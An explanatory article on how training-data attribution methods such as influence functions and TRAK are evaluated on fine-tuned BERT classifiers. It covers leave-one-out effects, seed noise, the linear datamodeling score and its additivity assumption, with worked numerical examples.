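# How training-data attribution methods are evaluated on fine-tuned transformer language models

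## What does it mean to trace a fine-tuned model's prediction to its training data?

Training-data attribution assigns each example in a model's training set a score for its effect on one of the model's predictions. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in deep learning to 2017, when Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to neural networks. Researchers have since used these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, explain individual errors and decide which data to keep. All of these uses depend on accurate scores, but accuracy is hard to check because an example's true effect is the difference between the model's prediction and that of a model trained without the example, which nobody has trained.

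Much of the testing of attribution methods on language models has used text classifiers of about a hundred million parameters, which sort a sentence or a pair of sentences into one of two classes. These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, which makes them useful because a laboratory can train one thousands of times, each time on a differently altered dataset, and see what effect the alterations had.

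### From pretrained network to classifier

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and repeatedly updates each vector using the others. BERT, the transformer used in most of the experiments on classifiers, is trained in two stages. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) carried out the first stage, pretraining, on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks that needed no human labels. For one task, they selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. For the other, they trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

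The second stage is fine-tuning, in which training continues from the pretrained weights on labelled examples of a single task. Devlin and colleagues put a special marker token at the front of every input and use the network's final vector for that token, $C$, as a summary of the whole text. A classification head, which is a new matrix $W$ with random initial values and one row per label, converts $C$ into label probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^\top)$. In the base version of BERT, $C$ has 768 entries, so a two-label task adds 1,536 weights to a network of roughly 110 million. Fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained weights as well as the new ones, so a single labelled example can change every parameter in the network.

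The labelled examples usually come from GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Attribution researchers repeatedly use three of these tasks.

The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Wang and colleagues built it from a question-answering dataset by pairing each question with every sentence of the Wikipedia paragraph it came from, then dropping pairs in which the question and sentence shared few words. The sentences that don't contain the answer are therefore still on the right subject and similar in vocabulary to the question. The training set has about 105,000 pairs. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses one pair as an illustration. Its question is "What genre of music is Lindisfarne classified as?", its sentence describes Lindisfarne as a folk-rock group with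 a Tyneside connection, and its correct label is yes.

SST-2 is a sentiment task with about 67,000 training examples from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. For example, "two hours I would gladly have back" (an invented example) would be labeled negative.

Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. *Attention Flows* (2020) gives the pair "Mount Olympus towers up from the center of the earth" and "Mount Olympus is in the center of the earth", with the label entailment. The RTE dataset has only about 2,500 training pairs, which makes it poorly suited to training a strong classifier but convenient for experiments that need more compute as the number of examples grows.

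Attribution scores for these classifiers cover only the fine-tuning examples. Every retraining starts from the same pretrained weights, so all the models being compared share whatever BERT learned from Wikipedia. The phrase "folk-rock" very likely appeared many times in BERT's pretraining data, but the scores don't reflect that exposure. They concern only how much a given labelled pair changed the answer, starting from this pretrained network.

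### The score and the effect it estimates

Park and colleagues give the definition that most later work follows. Let $S = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$ be the training set, where each $z_i$ is an input with its label, and let $z$ be the query, the test example whose prediction we want to trace. An attribution method is a function $\tau(z, S)$ that returns $n$ real numbers, where the $i$-th number is the attribution score of $z_i$ for that query. The scores depend on the query, so a training example that matters a great deal for a question about Lindisfarne may be irrelevant to a question about enzymes.

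The definition also needs a single number to stand for "the prediction". This is the model output function, $f(z; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. One natural choice is the loss on the query. Another is the margin,

$$f(z;\theta) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. A model with no preference between two labels has a margin of 0, one that gives the right label 90% has a margin of about 2.2, and at 99% the margin is about 4.6. The margin keeps growing as the model becomes more confident, whereas the probability itself flattens out near 1 and hides the difference between a secure answer and a very secure one.

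A score with a large absolute value means that the training example has a strong effect on the measured output $f$, and a positive score means that including the example raises $f$. A positive score therefore marks an example that helped the model towards the right answer if $f$ is the margin, but one that made the prediction worse if $f$ is the loss.

The most direct meaning such a score can have is the leave-one-out effect: remove one example, fine-tune again from the same pretrained weights, and compare. In symbols,

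$$\Delta_i(z) = f\big(z;\theta(S)\big) - f\big(z;\theta(S\setminus\{z_i\})\big),$$

where $\theta(S)$ are the parameters that result from fine-tuning on $S$. If the margin on the Lindisfarne question is 2.2 with some training pair included and 2.0 without it, the effect of that pair is +0.2. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, describe retraining of this kind as the accepted gold standard where the training procedure is available. They themselves subtract in the opposite order, as do Deng and colleagues, so the same pair would come out at −0.2. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check this first. The order in the formula above is the one kept from here on.

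Measuring every $\Delta_i$ is difficult because it requires so many models. Each $\Delta_i$ needs its own $\theta(S\setminus\{z_i\})$, since retraining without one example doesn't directly measure the effect of another. Extra queries add little computation because a retrained model can process thousands of them in one pass, but each extra training example requires another fine-tuning run. Park and colleagues used 50,000 QNLI pairs, about half of the full set. Measuring leave-one-out effects for all of them would take 50,000 fine-tuning runs, plus one on all 50,000 pairs.

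The study's timings allow a rough estimate of how long this would take. It reports 176,000 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor for 20,000 QNLI runs, or just under nine minutes each. At that rate, 50,000 runs would take about 306 days. Those runs probably used random halves of the data, as the study's image experiments did, so runs on 49,999 pairs would take about twice as long, or some twenty months in total. A laboratory with a hundred processors could finish in a week. But this estimate covers only one small model with one run per example, and far more runs per example are needed.

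### Same data, different model

Fine-tuning is partly random. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger version of BERT sometimes trained badly on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times from the same pretrained weights and kept the best result. The runs differed in the order of the training examples and in the initial values of the classification head. Many training recipes also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each step. The seed determines all these random choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even when the data are identical.

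Overall accuracy can conceal how different two models' predictions are. Two classifiers that each answer 90% of the questions correctly can disagree on 20% of them if their errors don't overlap. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examined fine-tuned models on GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, and found substantial variation across seeds in both the usual performance measures and the consistency of predictions on individual test points. Attribution is about individual test points, so this variation affects it directly.

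A difference between two runs on the same data cannot, by definition, be due to the data. The usual remedy is to aim at an average. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of one retrained model on a given query as

$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the seed, $F(S)$ is the expected output over all seeds, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero. The target is $F(S)$. The leave-one-out effect becomes $F(S) - F(S\setminus\{z_i\})$, and estimating either term means fine-tuning several times on the same data and taking the mean.

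The number of training runs needed depends on how large the noise is compared with the effect. For BERT on random halves of the 50,000 QNLI pairs, Vary and colleagues estimated a median noise-to-signal ratio of 0.19, meaning that the variance between seeds was about a fifth of the variance in expected output between one random half and another. That ratio compares the noise with the effect of exchanging thousands of examples at once. The noise is much larger relative to the effect of a single example. If the effects of single examples add up, the variance across random halves is about $n/4$ times the square of a typical single effect. With $n = 50{,}000$ and a ratio of 0.19, the noise in one run then has a standard deviation nearly fifty times the size of that typical effect. Shrinking the noise to the size of the effect would take almost 5,000 runs with the example and as many without it.

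This is a rough estimate, and effects are surely uneven. A few training pairs may have effects large enough to detect with a modest number of runs. For most of the training set, though, measuring the leave-one-out effect directly is infeasible on any realistic budget. Partly for this reason, the standard test of attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score, is based on changing a large part of the training set at once.

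Averaging over seeds also changes what the scores measure. Wei and colleagues point out that someone who retrains a model to attribute its behaviour is studying the training algorithm. For people who have only the finished model, they propose a different standard, which is to train that model a little further, with and without the example, and compare the results. An engineer who wants to know why one deployed classifier got the Lindisfarne question wrong may learn from retraining that models trained the same way usually get it right. In that case the error is largely due to the seed and may not be traceable to any particular training example.

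### Why inspection by eye is weak evidence

An easier check is to look at the highest-scoring examples and see whether they make sense. Park and colleagues do this for TRAK, the attribution method they introduce, but they warn that such inspection is "often subjective and unreliable", and their Lindisfarne query shows why.

The training pair with the highest TRAK score is labeled yes and combines the question "What genre of music is featured at Junk?" with a sentence about a nightclub that hosts dance acts. The pair with the lowest score is labeled no, and its question is about which genre Madonna started out in. All three questions, including the query's, are about musical genre, and the helpful pair shares the query's label while the harmful one does not, so the result seems plausible.

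However, the list looks convincing because its examples resemble the input. A crude program could produce much the same list without using the model, by searching for similar wording and sorting the results by label. The Madonna pair's label is also arguably a mistake, because its sentence says that she began her career as a disco diva, which seems to answer the question. One could explain the negative score by supposing that the mislabelled pair trained the classifier to reject good answers about genre. But one could explain a positive score just as easily, by supposing that the pair trained the classifier to recognize questions about genre, so inspecting the pair does not test whether the sign of its score is right.

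It can mislead in the other direction too. For the query "What can rubisco do by mistake?", about a plant enzyme, the highest-scoring training pair asks what clothing can provide during hazardous activities. The two share the words "What can" and the label "no". A classifier may well learn from the form of a question as much as from its subject, so the high score could be correct even though a reader would probably see it as a failure of the method. Only retraining many times without the clothing pair could show whether this classifier learned that way.

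Park and colleagues ran a similar retraining experiment on another task, using a 300-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short texts stating facts. They took questions that the model answered correctly after fine-tuning, removed selected texts, and fine-tuned again. Removing the texts that annotators had marked as stating the relevant facts cut accuracy on those questions by 12%. Removing the texts with the highest TRAK scores cut it by 34%. These figures are averages over 50 questions and eight models, they come from TRAK's inventors, and the model was not a classifier. Still, the gap is wide, and it is counterintuitive that the texts marked by annotators mattered less to the model than others that do not state the fact.

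An appealing list of examples therefore does not answer the two important questions about an attribution method: whether its scores predict how the model's output changes after retraining on different data, and how much computation they require. Computation matters because enough retraining would reveal those changes without an attribution method.

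## How is the linear datamodeling score computed, and what does it assume?

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method's attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training set. Park and colleagues introduced it alongside TRAK, and many later comparisons of attribution methods use it. LDS is based on the idea that scores that are accurate for individual examples should also predict the effect of removing thousands of examples at once, which is large enough to detect despite the noise from random seeds.

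### Predicting a model from its list of training examples

The score grew out of earlier work by the same group at MIT. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated retraining as a black box. A subset of the training set goes in, the model's output on one fixed query comes out, and an entire training run lies in between. They replaced the black box with a much simpler function, a datamodel, which predicts the output from nothing but the list of examples in the subset. What the examples contain plays no part. The simplest version is linear, with one weight per training example and a constant:

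$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i:\, z_i \in S'} \theta_i .$$

The weights were fitted by regression on the outputs of networks trained on many random subsets of the training data. To check the weights, more networks were trained on new subsets, and their outputs were compared with those the weights predicted.

Ilyas and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They fitted the weights using 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the images. They then compared the predictions with outputs averaged over 100 networks trained on each new half, and found a correlation above 0.99. That figure pools thousands of test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others whatever the training data, but the linear pattern also held for individual images. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025)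 still describes linear functions of this kind as a reasonable approximation of retrained outputs.

Park and colleagues kept the check and dropped the regression. Every attribution method supplies $n$ numbers for a query, and those numbers can take the place of the fitted weights. The prediction for a subset is then the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

$$g_\tau(z, S') = \sum_{i:\, z_i \in S'} \tau(z,S)_i .$$

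Apart from any retraining the method needed to produce its scores, retraining is needed only to check this prediction.

### The protocol

The test begins with $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each containing a share $\alpha$ of the examples. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets with $\alpha = 0.5$, so each of their QNLI subsets held 25,000 of the 50,000 pairs. On every subset they fine-tuned five models with different seeds, and for each query they averaged the five outputs:

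$$\bar f_j(z) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} f\big(z;\theta(S_j,\xi_r)\big), \qquad R = 5 .$$

This average estimates $F(S_j)$, the expected output over seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes this expectation in its definition of the score.

Each subset now has two numbers for a given query, the averaged output and the summed attribution scores. The LDS for that query is the Spearman rank correlation between them:

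$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,z) = \rho\Big(\big\{\bar f_j(z)\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{g_\tau(z,S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

Spearman's correlation compares only the order of two lists. To compute it, replace every number by its rank, take the difference $d_j$ between the two ranks of each subset, and, if there are no ties, apply

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} .$$

In a small invented case, a training set has six examples, with attribution scores of 3, 1, −2, 0.5, −1 and 2 for some query. We draw five subsets of three examples, retrain the model on each, and record the average margin on the query.

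| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Retrained margin | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 4, 6} | 5.5 | 5 | 1.6 | 4 | 1 |
| {3, 4, 5} | −2.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| {2, 3, 6} | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 1 |
| {1, 5, 6} | 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so the score is $1 - (6 \times 4)/(5 \times 24) = 0.8$. The attribution scores rank the worst subset correctly but reverse the order of the top two and of the next two.

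An LDS of 1 means that the scores rank every subset correctly, while scores unrelated to the model's behaviour have an average LDS of zero. A negative LDS usually indicates a sign mismatch. For instance, Bae and colleagues and Wei and colleagues define the leave-one-out effect with the opposite sign, and scores that follow their convention would give −0.8 in the table unless their signs were flipped first.

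The last step is to average the correlations over queries, which Park and colleagues did for 2,000 queries drawn at random from the validation set. Because each correlation is computed within a single query, a method can't raise its LDS just by separating easy queries from hard ones, as it could if the correlation were pooled across queries. The average doesn't show how much the correlations vary between queries. A method with an LDS of 0.4 may do moderately well on every query, or very well on half of them and no better than chance on the rest.

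Five subsets would be far too few in a real test. Of the 120 possible orderings of five items, eight give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a random ordering would do at least as well as the result in the table about once in fifteen tries. With 100 subsets, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Averaging over the 2,000 queries reduces this further, but by less than if the queries were independent, because they all share the same retrained models.

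Park and colleagues' error bars show a 95% bootstrap interval, which imitates repeating an experiment by reusing its data. To compute it, they draw 100 subsets at random with replacement from the original 100, so some appear several times and about 37 are left out. They then recompute each query's correlation and the average over queries, and repeat the procedure many times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these averages. They resample subsets because all queries share the same ones, so an unlucky draw would shift the results for every query together, and adding more queries would not correct this. The interval does not cover variation from the choice of queries, or from the particular models that the attribution method used to produce its scores.

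The test takes 500 fine-tuning runs, or about three days on one A100 processor at the speed of Park and colleagues' QNLI runs. The retrained models can be reused to test any number of attribution methods, since only the summed attribution scores change from one method to another. The software library *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore distributes trained models with its data-attribution benchmarks. Bae and colleagues likewise used 100 subsets and up to 2,000 queries, but retrained between 5 and 100 times on each subset, depending on the task, which required up to 10,000 models. Averaging over fewer seeds leaves more noise in the outputs, which tends to lower the correlation even for accurate scores.

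### What a rank correlation leaves out

The sums in the table span 8 units, from −2.5 to 5.5, while the retrained margins span only 1.7. A line fitted to the five points rises by about 0.19 in margin for each unit of summed score, so the scores exaggerate the effects of the training data roughly fivefold. Dividing all the scores by five would make them much more accurate predictions of the margins but leave the LDS unchanged at 0.8.

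The LDS ignores the scale of attribution scores, which is useful because many methods produce scores in arbitrary units. For example, Bae and colleagues' influence-function score omits a factor of one over the number of training examples that appears in its derivation. The factor is the same for every example, so omitting it does not change the ranking. A test that penalised errors of scale would mostly penalise conventions like this one. However, a high LDS does not show that the predicted effects are the right size. Predicting whether deleting a batch of data will lower a classifier's margin by 0.1 or by 1 requires a method that has passed a different check, such as the squared error of the predicted change.

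A constant offset also doesn't change the correlation, which is why Park and colleagues could leave out the $\theta_0$ of the original datamodels. Adding a constant to every individual score doesn't change the LDS either, because all the subsets are the same size and every sum therefore changes by the same amount. Subtracting 3 from each of the six scores in the example turns them into 0, −2, −5, −2.5, −4 and −1. Every sum falls by 9, the ranks stay the same, and the LDS is still 0.8, although four of the examples were supposedly helpful before and now none is.

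A good LDS thus supports the claim that one training example helps more than another. It cannot confirm that examples with negative scores are harmful, because it does not show which score corresponds to no effect. This hardly matters for choosing the most influential examples, but it matters a good deal to someone who plans to delete every example with a negative score.

Middling values are also easy to overinterpret. If the predictions and outputs have a roughly normal joint distribution, a rank correlation of 0.4 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.42, so the summed scores account for about 17% of the variation in outputs between subsets.

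### Additivity

Summing the scores over a subset assumes that the examples' effects add up. Park and colleagues point out that some methods adopt this assumption openly and others make it without saying so. Influence functions are in the latter group, and a short calculation shows why. Give each training example a weight $w_i$, equal to 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not, and treat the expected output as a smooth function $F(w)$ of all the weights. An influence function estimates the derivative of $F$ with respect to one weight, starting from the full training set. Extending those derivatives in a straight line to a subset $S'$ gives

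$$F(w) \approx F(1,\dots,1) - \sum_{i:\, z_i \notin S'} \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = c + \sum_{i:\, z_i \in S'} \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i},$$

where $c$ is the same for every subset. The right-hand side is a sum of fixed scores plus a constant, exactly the form that the LDS tests.

Duplicate training examples break the assumption that effects add. Suppose two training pairs are identical, and a model can learn what it needs for the query from either. Its margin on the query is 2 if the training subset contains at least one copy and 0 if it contains neither. With both copies in the training set, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so adding their effects predicts that removing both will change nothing, but the margin falls from 2 to 0. Giving each copy a score of 1 correctly predicts this drop, but wrongly predicts that removing only one copy will lower the margin by 1. No pair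 of scores works for every subset, because each score would have to equal 2 and their sum would also have to equal 2.

How much this lowers the linear datamodeling score depends on how often each case arises. In a large training set, a random half contains both copies, only the first, only the second or neither about equally often. If nothing else affects the query, the best linear prediction gives each copy a weight of 1 and accounts for two thirds of the variance in the margin. Its rank correlation with the true outputs is 0.82, and no other pair of scores gives a higher correlation. The arithmetic is the same in the opposite case, where two examples are useful only together.

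Exact copies are an extreme case, but partial redundancy must be common in QNLI, which pairs the same question with several sentences from one paragraph. TRAK computes its scores from models trained on random subsets of the data rather than the full set, partly to handle duplicated examples better.

Larger clusters of similar examples may distort the test less than pairs do. Suppose 100 training examples have nearly the same effect on the model. A random half of the training set will nearly always contain between 40 and 60 of them. Their combined benefit may rise steeply over the first ten examples and then level off, but almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line between 40 and 60. This is probably one reason linear datamodels worked so well on random halves of CIFAR-10. A high LDS is still limited evidence about the effect of deleting the whole cluster, because in practice no random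 half leaves out all 100 examples.

Ilyas and colleagues did test their linear datamodels on deletions of that more drastic kind. They removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen for their apparent relevance to a test image, and compared the predicted change in margin with the change after retraining. The rank correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite photographs. These figures pool deletions of very different sizes, which makes a high correlation easier to reach because larger deletions tend to have larger effects. Even so, additivity evidently held well beyond the random halves they had used to fit the weights. They still did not expect it to hold for every subset, since the best datamodel may not be linear. Their networks were image classifiers trained from scratch, so the result applies to fine-tuned BERT only by analogy.

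The usual defence of the assumption is that the methods under test already make it. Bae and colleagues cite the "inherently additive nature of most TDA techniques" (TDA is training-data attribution), and *dattri* justifies the summation in the same way. This is a convincing defence of using the LDS to compare such methods with one another. If a method gives each example one fixed number, adding those numbers is the natural way to make a prediction, and every method faces the same limit on how well that can work. But that limit is unknown, so when a method scores 0.5, the cause may be bad scores or interactions between examples that no list of scores could express. Weights fitted directly to retrained outputs give a rough idea of what is attainable, which is why Park and colleagues treat them as "an 'oracle' of sorts".

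### Datamodels with interactions

The defence also fails for methods that are not additive. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, developed a datamodel that can represent redundancy and complementarity directly. They divide the training data into $d$ groups and let $z_j$ be 1 if group $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Any function of the subset then has a unique expansion

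$$v(z) = c_\emptyset + \sum_i c_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, z_i z_j + \sum_{i<j<k} c_{ijk}\, z_i z_j z_k + \cdots$$

A linear datamodel omits every term that involves more than one group. For the two duplicates above, the expansion is $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_1z_2$, and attribution scores cannot represent the last term, $-2z_1z_2$.

The difficulty is the number of coefficients, which is $2^d$, or almost 17 million for 24 groups. One could keep only the pairwise terms, but some interactions involve many groups at once. Heidari and colleagues instead restrict the coefficients to a compact pattern, a tensor network, without limiting how many groups may interact. In one of their two versions the prediction is a sum of $R$ products,

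$$\hat v(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{j=1}^{d} \big(\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} z_j\big),$$

which takes $2dR$ numbers. Four products over 24 groups need 192. The duplicates need just two products, because their function equals $2 - 2(1-z_1)(1-z_2)$.

Their paper also shows, with an example, what the LDS cannot distinguish. The example has four training groups and a model that outputs 1, for success, only if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. The attribution scores are Shapley values, which average a group's effect over all the orders in which the groups could be added. By symmetry each group's Shapley value is 1/4, so every subset of two groups has a summed score of 1/2. Yet four of the six such subsets succeed and two, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, fail. Because the predictions for these subsets are all equal, their rank correlation with the outputs is undefined,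 even though the scores were computed with perfect knowledge of the function. A function in which each group adds 1/4 to the output has the same four Shapley values, so one cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two functions produced them.

The same loss appeared in experiments that retrained real models. In one task, small transformers had to chain three arithmetic relations. Two interchangeable groups of data taught each relation, and there were eight groups in total. A tensor network fitted to 128 retraining outcomes predicted the ranking of unseen four-group subsets with a correlation of 0.70. Reducing the network to Shapley values and summing them, as the LDS requires, lowered the correlation to 0.36. The same step lowered the correlation of a kernel regression, another nonlinear method, from 0.74 to 0.39. The linear datamodel's correlation was 0.34 either way because it models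 no interactions. The three methods therefore have nearly equal LDS scores, although the nonlinear methods' direct predictions had about twice the linear datamodel's correlation.

Heidari and colleagues designed that task to contain strong interactions, and it says little about how common such interactions are in ordinary fine-tuning. Their other experiments give a mixed picture:

- They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on documents about associations between sports and music, divided into ten optional groups. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on unseen subsets. A single tensor network explained 67%, and an ensemble of them 73%.
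- They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to classify news articles from the AG News dataset, using eight groups. Here they compared estimated Shapley values with exact ones. With 128 observed subsets, the median relative error was 0.36 for the linear datamodel and 0.33 for the better of the two tensor networks. Averaged over different numbers of observed subsets, simpler nonlinear methods did better than the tensor networks.
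- They retrained a naive Bayes classifier, which relies on word counts, on ten groups of AG News articles. The linear datamodel left about half of the variance unexplained, and the best tensor network left 4% or less.

Much of the failure of additivity in the naive Bayes experiment probably comes from how the examples were grouped. Each of the four news categories was spread over only two or three groups, so 57% of all possible subsets lack at least one category. A classifier trained without sports articles fails on sports in a way that a sum of small effects would not predict. Random halves of tens of thousands of individual examples practically never leave out a category. The experimental evidence against additivity therefore applies to coarse groups, such as whole data sources, while the case against it for the usual LDS on BERT-size classifiers is still mostly theoretical.

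Heidari and colleagues conclude that the LDS suits additive scores but is not enough on its own to evaluate a nonlinear datamodel. Correlating the datamodel's direct predictions with the retrained models' outputs would preserve the interactions but still ignore the size of effects, so they mainly report squared errors.

### Why the margin and not the loss?

The linear datamodeling score depends on which number represents the model's prediction. Ilyas and colleagues considered four candidates for a classifier: whether the answer is correct, the probability $p$ of the correct class, the loss, and the margin. They defined the margin as the raw score (logit) of the correct class minus the highest raw score among the other classes. For two-class tasks such as QNLI, this equals $\log(p/(1-p))$, the definition that Park and colleagues use. With more classes, the two definitions differ slightly because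 $1-p$ combines the probabilities of all the wrong classes.

The loss and the margin have a simple relation. A classifier's usual training loss is $L = -\log p$, and substituting the margin $f$ gives

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-f}\big).$$

This is the loss of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Park and colleagues build TRAK on this match because statisticians understand well how logistic regression depends on its training data. The loss falls whenever the margin rises, so if only one model were retrained per subset, ranking the subsets by loss would give exactly the reverse of ranking them by margin.

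The choice between margin and loss starts to matter when one averages over seeds. Suppose five models trained on subset A have margins of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −2, and five trained on subset B all have a margin of 2. For the query, A is better by average margin, 2.8 against 2, but worse by average loss, 0.44 against 0.13, because the one failed run contributes almost all of A's loss. The loss is nearly the same at a margin of 2 as at 4, but it grows almost in proportion to the size of a mistake, so a single unlucky seed can decide a subset's rank. Averages of five runs are therefore noisier with loss than with margin, and every attribution method will appear less accurate.

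Ilyas and colleagues tested for this sort of irregularity on CIFAR-10. They trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and, for each test image, checked whether the 200 outputs were consistent with a normal distribution, for which least-squares regression works best. Correctness, probability and loss failed the check on almost every image, while the margin passed. They present the check as a heuristic, and passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good datamodel. The check concerns images and regression, but skewed averages are equally a problem for a fine-tuned text classifier.

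Correctness is the clearest example of a poorly chosen output that limits how high any method can score. On more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained were either all right or all wrong. The output for such an image is the same for every subset, so the subsets cannot be ranked. If these queries were scored as zero, a perfect method could not average more than 0.7. Scores on the remaining queries are limited too. Suppose 100 models are retrained, one per subset, and 95 of them answer a query correctly. A method that ranked all 100 subsets perfectly by margin would have a rank correlation of only about 0.38 with these right-or-wrong outcomes, because it would rank the 95 subsets in order when their recorded outputs are identical. Even if half the models were right and half wrong, the correlation would be 0.87.

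The margin avoids these ties, but a shift in margin from 4.6 to 4.2 counts as much as a shift from 0.2 to −0.2, even though only the second changes the classifier's answer. On a query that the classifier always gets right, the LDS measures how well a method predicts small differences in confidence, which may not interest someone trying to explain errors. Bae and colleagues therefore let the choice of output depend on the purpose of the analysis, and list the loss, the margin and the log probability as options. Results for different outputs are not directly comparable, even when the model, data and attribution method are the same.

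## How do methods estimate influence from a finished model?

Some attribution methods need only the fine-tuned parameters, the training examples and the query. They estimate influence from the vectors that the network computes for each text or from gradients, which measure how the network's outputs respond to small changes in the parameters.

### Comparing vectors and comparing gradients

Representation similarity scores a training example by the cosine of the angle between its final summary vector $C$ and the query's, both taken from the fine-tuned BERT. Park and colleagues class this as a heuristic. If the label of a training pair were changed from yes to no and the model were left unchanged, the pair's score would stay the same, even though training on it would now push the classifier the other way. The score also ignores the choice of output $f$, and whether the model already fits the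 example so well that training on it changes almost nothing.

Gradients supply what is missing. The gradient $\nabla f(z;\theta)$ is a list of derivatives, one for each of BERT's 110 million parameters. A small step of gradient descent on one training example $z_i$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. The query's output then changes by about $-\eta\,\nabla f(z;\theta)^\top \nabla L(z_i;\theta)$. Dropping $\eta$ gives the gradient dot product. If $f$ is the margin, $L=\log(1+e^{-f})$ implies $\nabla L(z_i) = -(1-p_i)\nabla f(z_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives the correct label of $z_i$, and the score becomes

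$$(1-p_i)\,\nabla f(z;\theta)^\top\nabla f(z_i;\theta).$$

The label now matters, because swapping it reverses the gradient of the margin. How well the model fits the example also matters, because $1-p_i$ is close to zero when the fit is very good.

Wei and colleagues call this score Grad-Dot and note that it is the final-checkpoint case of TracIn, which adds up such products over training. They also test a version that divides the score by the lengths of the two gradients, but find no theoretical support for it. The division cancels the factor $1-p_i$, so an example the model fits almost perfectly can score as high as one it gets wrong.

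The dot product still leaves out the rest of the training set. A training pair gets the same score whether it is the only one of its kind or has 199 near-copies that make it redundant. A better estimate has to include how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions do this through the curvature of the training loss. Give one training example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and let $\theta(\epsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss:

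$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ J(\theta) + \frac{\epsilon}{n} L(z_i;\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L(z_j;\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the ordinary optimum $\theta^\star$, and $\epsilon=-1$ removes the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\nabla L(z_i;\theta(\epsilon)) = 0 .$$

The implicit function theorem says that this equation defines $\theta(\epsilon)$ as a smooth function near $\epsilon=0$, provided that the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^\star)$ has an inverse. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

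$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \frac1n \nabla L(z_i;\theta^\star) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^\star).$$

By the chain rule, the query's output changes at the rate $\nabla f(z;\theta^\star)^\top \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}$. Including the example moves $\epsilon$ from $-1$ to $0$, a change of one unit, so this rate is also the straight-line estimate of the leave-one-out effect $\Delta_i$. Without the constant $1/n$, the score is

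$$\tau_{\mathrm{IF}}(z)_i = -\,\nabla f(z;\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^\star).$$

The minus sign makes the score predict the effect of including an example. Using a training example as its own query confirms this. With the margin as $f$, the score is $(1-p_i)\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla f$, which is positive at a proper minimum, and including an example should raise its own margin. Bae and colleagues omit the minus sign because they predict the effect of removal. Park and colleagues also omit it, although they describe the score as the effect of giving an example more weight, so their version needs a sign flip before an LDS test.

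The inverse Hessian can reverse the ranking of training examples. In a hypothetical model with two parameters, the loss has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second. The gradient of the query's margin is $(1,1)$. A gradient step on training example A would move the parameters in the direction $(2,0)$, and a step on example B in the direction $(0,1)$. The dot products with the query gradient are 2 for A and 1 for B, but the influence scores, which divide by the curvature, are $2/10=0.2$ for A and $1/0.1=10$ for B. Training on the other examples would undo a change to the first parameter, but they barely constrain the second, so B largely determines its final value.

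### Why fine-tuning breaks the assumptions

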